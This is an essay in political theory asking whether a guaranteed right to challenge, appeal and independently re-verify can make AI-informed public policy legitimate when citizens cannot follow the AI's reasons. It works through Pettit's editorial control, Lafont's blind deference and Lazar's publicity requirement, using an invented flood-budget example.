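# Contestability instead of comprehension as a basis for legitimate AI-informed decisions

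## Public decisions that rest on AI conclusions citizens cannot follow

Governments base many policies on technical analysis, such as flood forecasts, tax revenue estimates, or comparisons of building programmes. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce some of that analysis. A public decision is AI-informed when the people or institutions making it rely on a conclusion that an AI system produced. Even if officials have checked the conclusion carefully, the people who live under the policy, and sometimes the minister who signed it, may be unable to follow the reasons for the conclusion.

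One proposal for dealing with this gap is to guarantee people ways to challenge the policy, appeal, and get a new, independent check of the conclusion, even though the reasons would remain as hard to follow as before. Whether that could be enough is a question for democratic theory, but also a practical one, because a right to challenge is worth little if nobody can use it.

### How experts can check a conclusion without following it

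Hurricane forecasters now use AI models without being able to fully trace how those models reach their conclusions. The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, first used AI models in live operations in 2025. Conventional models predict the weather by solving physical equations from the present state of the atmosphere, while AI models start from the same state and apply relationships learned from decades of past weather. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the Center tested the new models with its partners before forecasters began using them as guidance alongside their older tools. Researchers are still studying why a model gives a particular answer, and Hogsett expects a fuller account in a few years. James Franklin, a former branch chief at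 the Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that the models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract unaided.

The Center's staff can still score the forecasts, and after each season they measure how far each forecast position was from the storm's actual position. Because some storms are easier to predict than others, they also compare the error with that of a deliberately crude model based only on the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines the skill of a forecast as 100 × (*b* − *f*) / *b*, where *b* is the crude model's error and *f* is the forecast's. The official Atlantic forecasts reached a skill of 72 per cent at 48 hours in 2025, which means their error was a little over a quarter of the crude model's. Google DeepMind's AI model did slightly better than the official Atlantic forecasts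 from 12 to 72 hours ahead, which qualifies Hogsett's remark that the official forecast surpasses any single model. By September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's model was again ahead of the official track forecasts, this time across both oceans.

Nobody needs to understand the model to do this arithmetic. But the arithmetic measures only the model's past accuracy, and forecasters have to issue a warning before they can check the forecast for that particular storm. The Center can rely on the model's record because it forecasts every six hours and learns within five days how each forecast turned out. Most policy analysis gets no such feedback. An estimate of the damage a sea wall will prevent over fifty years has no record of its own, and the money will be spent long before it has one.

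It also matters who cannot follow the AI's reasoning. If only citizens cannot, they can question experts who can. If the minister cannot, the person accountable to voters can only repeat the result. If no expert can, nobody can explain the conclusion, and the decision depends entirely on the checks.

### Governments that already use AI for policy analysis

The most direct case is the United Arab Emirates, whose Cabinet approved a system of 32 AI advisors in September 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The advisors analyse the policies and legislation that come before ministers, assess their financial, economic, social and environmental impact, and make recommendations based on an approved set of sources. The core principles the Cabinet announced for the system cover confidentiality and cybersecurity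 but don't include a way for residents to challenge a recommendation. Later that month, AI tools shaped the discussion of public programmes at Abu Dhabi's top executive body, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). Both cases show reliance on AI analysis, but because the Emirates are not a democracy, they provide little evidence about what citizens of a democracy ought to accept.

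Federal agencies in the United States rely on AI more narrowly, but they use it to process the public's objections. They must usually publish a draft of a binding rule and invite comments before issuing it. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports the draft, opposes it or is neutral, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. The law requires agencies to reach their rules by reasoned decision-making, and former federal officials warn that courts could overturn rules made with tools whose workings people generally cannot understand. A model that misreads an objection as support would also weaken one of the means of challenge that the proposal to base legitimacy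 on contestability depends on.

British officials have used AI at an earlier stage, to gather evidence. Policy Atlas and Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, report on a tool that searches for policy research and summarises it. Civil servants tried it on live policy questions, among them 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care. Work by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge gives a reason to treat this as more than clerical help. They ran 63 United Nations documents through four different ways of using AI to analyse text and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. According to Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, they concluded that the choice is a governance decision because it shapes the evidence on which a government will act.

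In some official uses of AI, nobody seems to have checked anything. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, collects examples in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*. In Tasmania, the Treasury questioned a hotel developer's claims about new jobs, but two other government offices called the numbers reasonable after consulting Microsoft's Copilot. The obvious remedy there is a proper check. It is harder to know what to do when a government has checked an AI's conclusion and citizens still cannot follow the reasons for it.

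### An invented example: 80 million for the coast

Suppose a government has 500 million to spend on flood defences, and an AI analysis recommends moving 80 million of it from an inland town to a stretch of coast. Officials check the analysis and find no error, and the minister adopts the recommendation.

The recommendation depends partly on data about river levels, land heights, and the number of people in each place. It also depends on a method for turning those data into damage forecasts, and nobody in government can follow that method. Finally, it depends on value weights, which set how much one kind of benefit counts against another. One of these weights sets how much future lives count.

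A simplified example shows how much the decision can depend on that one weight. Suppose the 80 million would save 10 lives in the inland town within a few years, or 30 lives on the coast in about fifty years, when the sea is higher. If every life counts the same, the coast should get the money. If the analysis instead discounts future benefits by 3 per cent a year, a common kind of adjustment in economics, a life saved in fifty years counts for 1/1.03⁵⁰, or about 0.23, of a life saved today. The 30 lives on the coast then count as about 7, fewer than the town's 10, so the money stays with the town. The data and the method are the same in both cases. A check could confirm that the system applied the 3 per cent correctly, but not that 3 per cent was the right figure, because that depends on what the living owe to people in the future.

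### What the main terms mean

Legitimacy is the moral standing of a public decision that entitles a government to impose it, even on those who disagree. The residents of the inland town may think the decision is mistaken and still owe it their compliance, as they might after losing a fair vote. Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people in fact accept a decision or decision-maker as entitled to their compliance. A decision can have either one without the other, since a government could win wide acceptance for a rigged analysis or meet furious resistance to a sound one. Many writers use "legitimacy" for both. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, for example, uses it to mean a widespread belief among the governed that those in power exercise that power rightfully, which is perceived legitimacy. Abiri's main point, which holds under either meaning, is that good performance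 is not enough because people also ask by what right a system's operators set its aims.

Comprehension is the ability to follow the reasons for a conclusion, as opposed to knowing that the conclusion passed a check. A forecaster who knows DeepMind's error figures knows that its forecasts passed a check but cannot follow the reasons for them. Abiri distinguishes systems that are too complex for anyone to follow from systems that are obscure because their owners keep the data or the workings secret. A government can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but a complex system may still be impossible to follow after full disclosure.

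A decision is contestable if people can challenge it before someone with the power to change it, with a real prospect of success. A complaints address that leads to an official with no authority over the budget does not make the flood decision contestable, and neither does a court that always defers to the government's analysts. The forum is the court, tribunal, ombudsman or other panel that hears and decides the challenge. An appeal is a request for a higher or separate body to reconsider a decision, including a forum's own ruling on a first challenge.

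Computer scientists often study recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different result. A loan applicant, for example, might be told to pay off a credit card and apply again. Recourse resembles an appeal, but it rests on the assumption that the original decision was correct, while a person who appeals argues that it was wrong.

Independent re-verification is a fresh check of a conclusion by a party that neither produced it nor depends on its producer. If the company that built the flood model runs it again, it is only repeating its own work. A university team with its own funding, working from the same river data, would come much closer to an independent check.

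### Challenging one's own case and challenging a policy

Most work on contestable AI concerns decisions about individuals. Tshilidzi Marwala's essay *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026) uses a loan, a welfare benefit and parole as examples. The person challenging such a decision usually has better information than the system, because the relevant facts are about her own life. She also has a reason to act, because the decision harms her. If she wins, the body hearing her challenge changes one result, and hardly anyone else loses.

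Little of this applies to the flood decision. The town's residents may know of a blocked culvert that the official maps leave out, but most of the analysis concerns other people's homes and future floods. Thousands of residents share the loss, so each has only a weak reason to spend years on a case, and the law may not grant any of them standing, the right to bring one. If the town wins, the coast loses 80 million, so its residents need a hearing too. Delay also matters, because a ruling can do little for the town once the sea wall is half built.

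The forum can correct a wrong river level much as it would correct a wrong income figure in a benefits case. But it has no record against which to check the weight given to future lives, and judges who substituted their own weight would be making policy.

Some of the requirements for contesting individual decisions also apply to policies. Like a benefits claimant, someone challenging a policy needs to know that an AI conclusion played a part in it, and needs access to the material and a forum with power over the outcome. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on public-sector AI, defines contestability broadly enough to cover some of this. It includes third parties among those who may challenge a decision, and lists audits as a way of doing so, alongside requests to revise a single result. Recourse, in which people change their own circumstances to get a different result, hardly carries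 over, because a town at risk of flooding, for example, cannot move to higher ground.

Challenges to individual decisions also do not add up to a challenge to the policy. Suppose the government refuses grants to homeowners in the inland town because the new plan ranks the town as low priority. Each owner can appeal, but each refusal may be correct under the plan, and even a thousand appeals would not change the town's ranking.

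### A strong and a weak form of the proposal

In its strong form, the proposal holds that contestability replaces comprehension, so a policy whose grounds no citizen can follow is as legitimate as one whose grounds everyone can follow, provided that people have guaranteed and working means to challenge it, appeal, and obtain independent re-verification. The weak form concedes that something of value is lost when citizens cannot follow the reasons. Means of challenge make up for part of that loss, but some policies may remain less legitimate than they would be if citizens understood the reasons, however good the appeals.

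Marwala argues in the essay that if no one can explain why a system refused a person a benefit, that person has no meaningful way to appeal. This is a direct objection to the strong form, because contestability would then depend on comprehension and could hardly replace it. The same assumption is common in the field. According to *Two Means to an End Goal*, both design research and policy texts describe explanation as what enables people to contest decisions.

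The flood case suggests that this is too hasty. The town's residents could show that a gauge was faulty, argue that future lives should count for less, or present a rival analysis that favours the town. They could do all this without following the government's method, but they could not point to the step where the method goes wrong. If the fault lies there, only re-verification is likely to expose it. A computer can check some mathematical proofs line by line, but in a dispute over floods the forum may face two analyses that disagree, with no reasons it can follow for preferring either.

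Defenders of the strong form can also reply that comprehension was never the standard. Few citizens can follow a central bank's models, and Marwala accepts that government has always been partly opaque. But when human experts advise, somebody understands the reasons, and critics can cross-examine that person. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a chapter by Bertsou and co-authors that compares expert advice with AI advice. Both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make those decisions harder to understand, question and hold to account. The comparison with experts therefore gives the strong form less support when no specialist can follow the AI's analysis.

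Abiri comes close to the weak form, arguing that opacity makes a system less legitimate even when it is accurate, but that there are credible substitutes for explanation when nobody can explain each decision. Authorities can publish stable principles on what a system is meant to do and what it will not do, send short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and give people a predictable review that ends in a reasoned reply. For the flood budget, they would publish the aims and the value weights in plain words, while the forecasting method stayed obscure. Abiri still requires that ordinary people understand the framework the system works within, so review supplements that understanding and does not replace it.

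Abiri's argument also concerns what people will accept. Even if it is right, a defender of the strong form still has to show that citizens' power to challenge a decision gives a government the moral standing to impose it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of democracy is the natural place to look for that argument.

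## How the power to challenge a decision could make it legitimate

Pettit bases his argument on the idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will. A servant with a kind master is still unfree, because she can do as she likes only while the master stays kind. This account differs from the more familiar view that people are free whenever nobody is actually interfering with them, as Axtmann explains in *Freedom and Political Form* (2019).

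Governments levy taxes and decide which towns get flood walls, and nobody can opt out. Pettit holds that a government can interfere in people's lives like this without dominating them, so long as they share control over the government. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit prefers to base a state's legitimacy on this control rather than on the state's benefits or merits. If benefits were enough, a government could justify following an AI system by pointing to its results. But if legitimacy depends on control, the residents of the inland town can accept that the flood analysis was excellent and still ask what power they had over the decision.

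### Two mistakes that a democracy has to avoid

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, proposes that popular control means people controlling government so that public reasons guide it, rather than government carrying out the people's collective will. A public reason is a consideration that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to policy and expects everyone else to accept. Examples include "this plan would save more lives" and "this plan would make life harder for people in the countryside", but not "this plan would make my land more valuable". People can share the same public reasons and still disagree about how much each one should count.

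Pettit says a government makes a false negative when it overlooks a policy that public reasons support, and a false positive when it adopts one that they do not support. Elections mainly guard against false negatives. Parties that want votes have to look for policies people could endorse, and the prospect of the next election gives them a reason to keep their promises.

Elections do much less about false positives, and sometimes produce them. A majority may pass policies that serve its own interests at a minority's expense. Insiders may secretly use office, money or connections to shape a policy in their own interests. Pettit's remedy is to let people challenge a decision by arguing that public reasons do not support it and that the government should therefore amend or drop it.

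The flood plan could be a false positive of either kind. Coastal voters might outnumber the town's, or the minister might want to please a coastal constituency that her party could lose at the next election. To guard against that temptation, Pettit suggests in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) that an independent commission review large spending in closely fought seats. AI analysis could make such favouritism harder to detect, because officials could hide it in a method that nobody can follow.

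### Controlling a decision without drafting it

Pettit compares the people at elections, where they act together through their representatives, to the author of the laws. When they challenge a law or policy, they act separately, as individuals or groups, like an editor going through someone else's draft. He calls this editorial control.

A newspaper editor has interventional control when she rejects an article, changes it or negotiates changes with its author. She has inhibitory control when authors leave out what they think she would object to. She also has virtual control over every article, even one she prints unchanged, because she could have stopped it. She therefore shares responsibility for it.

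The same forms of control could apply to the flood plan. If residents get the plan amended, they have intervened. If officials recheck the river gauges because they expect a hearing, the residents have inhibited them without doing anything. If the residents know about the plan, have a good way to challenge it and decide to leave it alone, they have virtual control over it. Pettit's test for control without intervention is whether the government would have acted differently if the people's views had been different.

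Virtual control matters a good deal for AI-informed policy because people will challenge only a few of the thousands of decisions a government makes. A theory that counted only actual challenges would leave most decisions outside popular control. An editor can also control an article she could not have written, which suggests that people could control decisions they could not have reached themselves. But she has to be able to read the article, so the comparison fits badly when nobody can follow the grounds for a conclusion.

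### Making challenges easier, and making them less necessary

Some of the institutions Pettit describes make it easier to challenge a decision. These include courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, a parliamentary opposition, a free press and campaign groups. Others reduce the need for challenges by making objectionable decisions less likely, much as a newspaper gives its authors guidelines. A constitution can forbid certain policies. A government can consult the public before it decides, or leave some decisions to appointed bodies that are independent of politicians, such as a central bank, an electoral commission or a statistics office.

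For the flood budget, an independent statistics office could supply the population figures, and an auditor could check the costings before the minister signed. The government could also consult people on how much weight to give future lives before anyone ran the analysis. Pettit concedes that lobbies can easily dominate a consultation. To avoid this, he suggests a deliberative opinion poll, in which a random sample of perhaps three hundred people discuss an issue, seek information about it and then record their views. A question about future lives seems well suited to such a poll, since the participants could debate it without understanding the forecasting method.

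Unlike most work on contestable AI, Pettit's theory covers general laws and policies from the start. His forums are harder to apply to policies, though, because tribunals and ombudsmen mostly hear complaints from one person about one case. For policies he relies more on groups that campaign on causes such as the environment or public health, and he thinks they probably matter more for challenging policies than elected representatives do.

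Pettit describes a bias in campaigning. When a policy helps many people a little and hurts a few people a lot, the few have more reason to organise and find it easier. The town's residents could organise against the flood plan, but the people a sea wall would save in fifty years cannot, and many of them are not yet born. A system that responded only to challenges would tend to favour the town, whatever the merits of the plan.

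### What a challenge needs in order to count

A complaint that has no effect gives people no control over a decision. Pettit therefore requires that challengers have "some prospect of success" and that the forum hearing them be separate from the elected bodies whose decisions it tests. Without that separation, he argues, the process would not test the decision properly, and challengers would not have confidence in it.

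Three background conditions have to hold as well. People must share a stock of public reasons, or they would have nothing to appeal to. It must be clear what the government is doing and how it claims to justify its actions, which might mean requiring officials to put their reasons on record. And different social groups must trust the forums enough to expect them to uphold good challenges and reject bad ones.

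The need for reasons is fundamental to Pettit's theory, and he uses it to explain why a country should not govern itself by constant referendums. Suppose three people vote on three linked statements about the town's flood defences. I made up the statements, but the logic follows Pettit's own example.

| | The river will rise | If the river rises, the town needs a wall | The town needs a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
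| Voter A | Yes | No | No |
| Voter B | No | Yes | No |
| Voter C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A parliament or a minister can notice the contradiction and resolve it, but millions of separate voters cannot, so nobody could challenge the result by argument. Pettit concludes that the people should mostly govern through representatives, who can answer for their reasons.

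A challenger can argue that the government's stated grounds are not public reasons, or that they do not support the decision. If nobody can explain how the flood model got from river levels to expected deaths, the challenger cannot take the second argument past that step. Pettit's account therefore gives some support to Marwala's claim that people cannot appeal without an explanation.

The minister still has to answer for the decision. If she discounts future lives at 3 per cent for floods while a colleague uses 1 per cent for vaccines, even residents who understand neither model can demand that the government reconcile the two rates. Pettit's texts leave open whether "our system forecasts that this plan will save more lives" is a sufficient reason to put on record.

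### Suspending judgment without giving it up

Even with good forums, nobody has time to examine every policy, so people have to take most decisions on authority. Warren (1996), in *Deliberative Democracy and Authority*, argues that in a democracy this is only a limited suspension of judgment, which people can risk because they can challenge those in authority and hold them publicly accountable. He observes that radical democrats, conservatives and most liberals instead think of authority as a surrender of judgment, which would make relying on it look undemocratic.

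A resident of the town might leave river forecasting to the flood agency for years, then start asking questions when her street floods on a day the agency had called safe. She could not do this if she had surrendered her judgment to the agency. Warren thinks that deferring while keeping the ability to question also improves democracy, because people can save their time and knowledge for the issues that matter most to them.

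In a related argument, Moore (2017) claims in *Critical Elitism* that experts' authority depends in the end on the public's judgment, which the public has to exercise where protest, opposition and scrutiny are real possibilities. He uses climate science to show that contesting experts brings benefits as well as risks. He also expects people who stay out of a dispute to form a considered view of whether the experts deserve their authority.

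Warren's and Moore's arguments are easiest to apply to human experts, whom critics can cross-examine. A resident can stop trusting an AI model that no specialist can follow, but she cannot then judge its reasoning for herself, so she can take back only part of the judgment she suspended.

### The argument in numbered steps

Applied to AI-informed policy, the argument runs as follows, with the source of each step in brackets.

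1. What entitles a government to impose decisions on people who disagree is that they share control over it. (Pettit)
2. Elections give people part of this control. The ability to challenge decisions gives them another part, even when they choose not to use it. (Pettit)
3. The ability to challenge gives people control when the government makes its reasons clear, a separate and trusted forum hears the case, and the challenge has some prospect of success. (Pettit)
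4. People who accept a conclusion on authority do not surrender their judgment, provided that they can still challenge it and hold those responsible to account. (Warren, with Moore close to this view on experts)
5. A government can meet these conditions even when a policy rests on an AI conclusion that nobody can follow, because people can dispute the data and the value weights and obtain independent re-verification of the rest. (None of the three)
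6. An AI-informed policy can therefore be legitimate even though citizens cannot follow the AI's reasons. (None of the three)

The argument is most likely to fail at step 5. This step is partly a practical claim, which fails if independent re-verification is impossible or if forums cannot understand the results. It also assumes that recorded reasons can include a conclusion whose grounds are obscure.

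The strong form of the proposal also has to assume that understanding the reasons for a policy would add nothing to its legitimacy once people can challenge it effectively. Pettit, Warren and Moore don't argue for that, and Pettit's demand for clear reasons counts somewhat against it. In step 2, elections provide part of the legitimacy, so the argument does not show that a right of appeal alone could legitimise the AI advisors in the United Arab Emirates.

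It is also not entirely clear why Pettit values challenges. Roussin (2013), in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie*, reads him as valuing democracy purely as a means to good decisions. If that were his only reason, an AI system that made fewer mistakes than any tribunal would weaken the case for having tribunals. Step 1 draws on the other strand of Pettit's thought, in which people who cannot challenge a government are at its mercy even when it decides well. This strand supports the proposal better, because the proposal then does not depend on challengers usually being right.

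### The objection that nobody elected the forum

Pettit relies on judges, ombudsmen and auditors, whom voters do not usually choose. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) illustrates his idea with the House of Lords, which took up the government's Welfare Reform Bill in January 2012. A critic could use the same example against him, since the Lords is the unelected chamber of the British parliament. Urbinati (2012), in *Competing for Liberty*, traces the problem to the Roman tradition that Pettit draws on, whose idea of liberty developed in opposition to democracy as well as monarchy.

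Roussin develops the objection in most detail. Citizens disagree about what the common good requires, a point she takes from the political theorist Richard Bellamy. When an unelected body overturns a policy in the name of the common good, it replaces the elected representatives' view with its own disputed one, and voters have no further appeal. Roussin concludes that this could bring back the domination that Pettit wants to prevent.

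She would prefer forums with more popular participation, such as the citizens' assemblies of British Columbia and Iceland. She also mentions John McCormick's proposal to revive the Roman tribunes, officials who protected ordinary citizens, but finds it rather fanciful. White (2014) lists both McCormick's "Machiavellian democracy" and Pettit's work among republican theories, so the disagreement is partly between republicans.

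Pettit replies that elections would spoil some of these roles. Politicians who drew their own constituency boundaries would be tempted to favour themselves, and an elected auditor would face a similar temptation. In *Democracy* (2024), Pettit adds that people can control appointed officials through open selection procedures, precise briefs and suitable checks. He points out that Athens, the original democracy, held hardly any elections. By then he counts citizens' assemblies among the bodies that can contest government on the people's behalf, which brings him closer to Roussin.

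His reply works better for questions of fact, such as a disputed river level, than for questions of value, such as how much weight to give future lives, because being impartial doesn't give judges special insight into values. Axtmann fears that Pettit would give questions of value to experts. He quotes a passage in which Frank Lovett and Pettit say that empirical study must settle matters such as whether to choose means-tested benefits or a basic income. Axtmann inserted the words "by expert bodies" into the quotation, but the passage does leave little room for disagreement about values.

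Limiting the forum's powers would be one way to meet the objection. The forum could strike out a plan that rests on a bad figure or an undisclosed weight, and return the decision to the minister or parliament. It would still have real power over the outcome, but elected politicians would still choose the weights. Pettit's theory doesn't rule this out, since he leaves the design of institutions to evidence about what works.

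A forum that can stop bad policies can also stop good ones. If the town wins on a mistaken argument and the sea wall is never built, the challenge has produced a false negative, the error that elections are supposed to prevent. Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, discusses the related complaint that too many bodies with a veto lead to gridlock. He blames the gridlock in the United States on an unusually radical division of power, and thinks that a moderate division like Australia's largely avoids it. He presents parts of this comparison as tentative, and it concerns whole systems of government, so we can infer little from it about how many appeals a flood plan can face and still go ahead.

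### The objection that silence may mean nothing

Under virtual control, a government can treat the absence of protest as a sign that people have control. But people also keep quiet when they don't know that anything is wrong. If the residents of the town never learned that an AI analysis had moved the 80 million, the minister could not infer from their silence what they thought of it.

Pettit can accept this. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, he says that people have standby control, his other name for virtual control, when they or their intermediaries are "manifestly able" to use their powers but hold back because they are more or less content. In his 2024 account, contestation requires freedom of information, and in 2002 he already assumed an alert public and independent, competing media. So by his own standards, a government that hides its use of AI cannot claim that people's silence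 shows they have control.

Disclosure solves only part of the problem. Suppose the government publishes everything, but the flood model undercounts deaths in basement flats, most of which are in the town. Nobody notices, because nobody can follow the method. The residents would object if they knew, and a tribunal would uphold their objection, but the plan goes ahead as it would if they had approved of the undercount. By Pettit's test, they have no control over that part of the decision because their views about it make no difference.

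People may not see a loss of this kind as something to contest. Axtmann quotes Pettit's hope that people who lose out in a democracy can see their loss as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will, and objects that the losses often follow from differences in power. An AI analysis could strengthen that objection, because a loss that results from a computer model can easily look like bad luck even though somebody chose the data and set the weights.

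The best reply is that Pettit lets intermediaries act for the people. An independent auditor might compare the model's forecasts with deaths in past floods and find that they are poor for streets with basement flats. If competent auditors with a record of finding such faults have looked for them, the residents' silence means more. The auditors then exercise much of the control, and the residents trust them to do it well. The philosopher Cristina Lafont would call that trust blind deference if the residents had no reason to expect the auditors' conclusions to match what they themselves would decide on reflection.

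## Whether citizens must also understand the reasons

Whether the residents' trust in an auditor is blind depends on what they have reason to expect, which is separate from how much they understand. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes three senses of blind deference. It is politically blind when a person has no reason to expect the outcome to match her own considered judgment, as when a voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin. It is reflectively blind when she has no reason at all for deferring to that particular body, and informationally blind when she knows nothing about the issue.

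Suppose one resident of the inland town cannot read a flood model but knows that the flood agency works to priorities she shares. She is informationally blind, yet on this account she still takes part in governing herself. Her neighbour accepts an AI system's spending recommendations because its forecasts have been excellent, without knowing what priorities its designers gave it. He has a reason to defer, so he is not reflectively blind. But he is politically blind, and Lafont thinks a democracy cannot ask that of people.

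### Deferring to experts and still governing oneself

Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, writes that citizens need not become scientists, so long as the priorities behind a decision match their own. A central bank may set interest rates, for example, but citizens must first settle through public debate how much unemployment matters compared with inflation. In the Covid pandemic, doctors and economists could describe the choices, but only the public had the right to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives.

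A record of correct decisions would not be enough for a citizen to make a policy her own. Suppose a majority approves the gene editing of human embryos, and she goes along because she thinks the majority is usually right. The policy might be right because gene editing is harmless, because its benefits outweigh its risks, or because utilitarianism is true. Each reason would commit her to different conclusions on other issues. Until she knows which one applies, she can obey the policy but cannot fit it in with her other beliefs.

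Lafont aims this argument at majorities, but it applies at least as well to an AI system that recommends moving 80 million to the coast. The recommendation could rest on the view that future lives count fully, or on the higher price of coastal houses. A resident who does not know which reason it rests on cannot tell what she would be agreeing to when the same system is used for next year's vaccine budget.

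The political theorist Robert Goodin disagrees with Lafont about when accepting a decision rule is compatible with self-government, and she answers him with two of his own cases. In the first, a citizen accepts majority rule because a mathematical proof has convinced her that, under certain conditions, it gets her what she wants most often. Lafont agrees that this acceptance is not blind, since the citizen expects the decisions to match her views. In the second, a citizen accepts majority rule because she thinks it is the most likely to produce correct decisions. Goodin considers this self-government too, because citizens chose the rule and supply the votes. Lafont does not, because a correct decision might still conflict with what the citizen values. An electorate that agreed to follow an AI system for its accuracy would be in much the same position as the second citizen, but would not even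 supply the votes.

In *A Citizen-Centered Theory*, Mansbridge (2020) objects that deference comes in degrees and is rarely blind. People have learned that they sometimes reach their goals better by putting a court or a central bank beyond their immediate control. If they authorised the institution and can still revoke its powers, she does not think they are deferring blindly. She would ask how much deference the institution requires, how well its defenders can justify that deference, how democratically people adopted it, and what means of control and challenge remain.

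Lafont replies that choosing freely to defer does not make the deference less blind. Citizens who let a dictator decide everything would not be living in a democracy just because they could change their minds later. That seems right about the flood plan, since residents could have the power to switch the AI system off and still not know whether this plan reflects their priorities. Still, Mansbridge's questions are useful for an institution that decides thousands of matters, few of which anyone will look at closely. She also holds that an opportunity to contest laws gives them only partial legitimacy, because people who have it may still not see the laws as their own. This view is close to the weak form of the proposal.

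### What the losers of a case get

Lafont also defends the right to challenge laws in court. Goodin suggests that this right is little consolation to people whose challenge fails. Lafont answers that the losers get specific reasons for the ruling, which they can use to build a better challenge, and that a citizen can reopen the debate without first assembling a majority. But the right has to be effective. Lafont says that litigants need evidence of past successes, or they may suspect that the courts are a farce, as they often are in authoritarian states that pretend to be democracies. An effective right to challenge laws is necessary for self-government but not sufficient.

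Only some of this defence applies to the flood plan. Her main examples are laws that litigants believe violate their fundamental rights, whereas a dispute over flood spending is mostly about benefits and priorities. Her answer to Goodin also depends on the court giving reasons. If a tribunal told the town only that a second AI analysis had agreed with the first, the residents would learn very little that they could use in a later dispute.

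A defender of contestability can accept most of this. Lafont's theory requires that the priorities behind the plan come from the public, not that anyone understand the flood model. A right to challenge those priorities is one way to enforce that requirement. But people can have this right without knowing what the priorities are, so the government has to publish them in a form that residents can understand.

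### Being able to tell that a government is legitimate

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases the case for explanation on the nature of authority. A government must have good aims, exercise its power in the right way, and have a right to that power. A flood plan that saves many lives has a good aim, but the minister may still have reached it in the wrong way or lacked the authority to adopt it.

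Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that citizens must be able to determine that they are being governed legitimately. He thinks a state that uses its power for justified ends could hardly count as legitimate if its citizens could never find out whether it held or exercised that power properly.

He also imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only the people it picks, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The passer-by cannot tell a constable from an impostor, so the order gives her no reason to obey. The town tried to give the constables authority but failed because it appointed them in secret.

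Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, whose members authorise the use of power. Scholars more often argue that officials owe explanations to the person they have made a decision about. Lazar's argument is therefore easier than most to apply to general policies, which may not settle any single person's case.

His standard is what a reasonably competent citizen could work out. Officials have to explain which rules and data the system used and who was responsible for each decision, disclose the value judgments that went into the design, and show how easily the result could have been different. They do not have to tailor the explanation to each person or give a technical account of how a model works.

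Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used to send thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes under a rule that should not have been used. Citizens could see what was wrong without an explanation of the software. However, averaging is simple arithmetic, so the case is only limited evidence about methods that no specialist can follow.

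In Lazar's view, contestability is part of legitimacy because people must be able to hold the powerful to the rules. They cannot do that unless they can tell whether someone has broken a rule, so a right to challenge cannot replace publicity. Defenders of contestability have little reason to reject this. Challengers would need most of the explanations Lazar asks for anyway, and none of those explanations requires anyone to follow the flood model from start to finish. A competent citizen could use the result of an independent re-verification to help judge the government.

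But Lazar also thinks something is lost when nobody understands the reasons. He describes a person who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does very well. She governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. Similarly, a community that relies on models that even AI scientists cannot really understand is less self-determining than it could be.

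Comparing a well-tested model to a horoscope is a little unfair, since horoscopes have no record of being right. But while testing gives the community a reason to believe the forecast, it doesn't show why the forecast is true. The strong form of the proposal holds that the community loses nothing by lacking that explanation, and the horoscope case is a good reason to doubt this.

### Opacity as a ground of illegitimacy

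A stricter view of publicity requires officials to base each decision on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case, and to make those reasons accessible to the people affected. Decisions based on machine learning often meet neither requirement. The system classifies a person by her resemblance to other people, which is like fining a driver because she is in a sports car and people in sports cars often speed. And often nobody can explain how the system determined the resemblance.

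The complaint about resemblance is much weaker for general policies. A flood plan is about whole populations, so statistical reasons are the right kind for it. The complaint about access still applies, because residents who cannot access the reasons cannot check that the plan serves the aims parliament set.

Even on this stricter view, a government could use an opaque system if it had openly given its reasons for adopting the system and if the bodies that hear appeals did not rely on opaque systems. This arrangement is already a form of contestability, but it would restrict one kind of re-verification, since a tribunal could not settle the town's case simply by deferring to a second AI system that nobody understood either.

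The philosopher John Danaher uses opacity to argue against what he calls algocracy, or rule by algorithm. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand how those decisions are made. Algorithmic systems may produce better decisions while making both harder, so the way a government reached a better decision may still not be legitimate.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) finds this argument too simple. It argues that opacity takes away legitimacy when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public, but not by itself. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these obligations in the relevant way, so the standards people use for human governments apply to them somewhat less strongly. Critics of algocracy would therefore need another ground for their objection.

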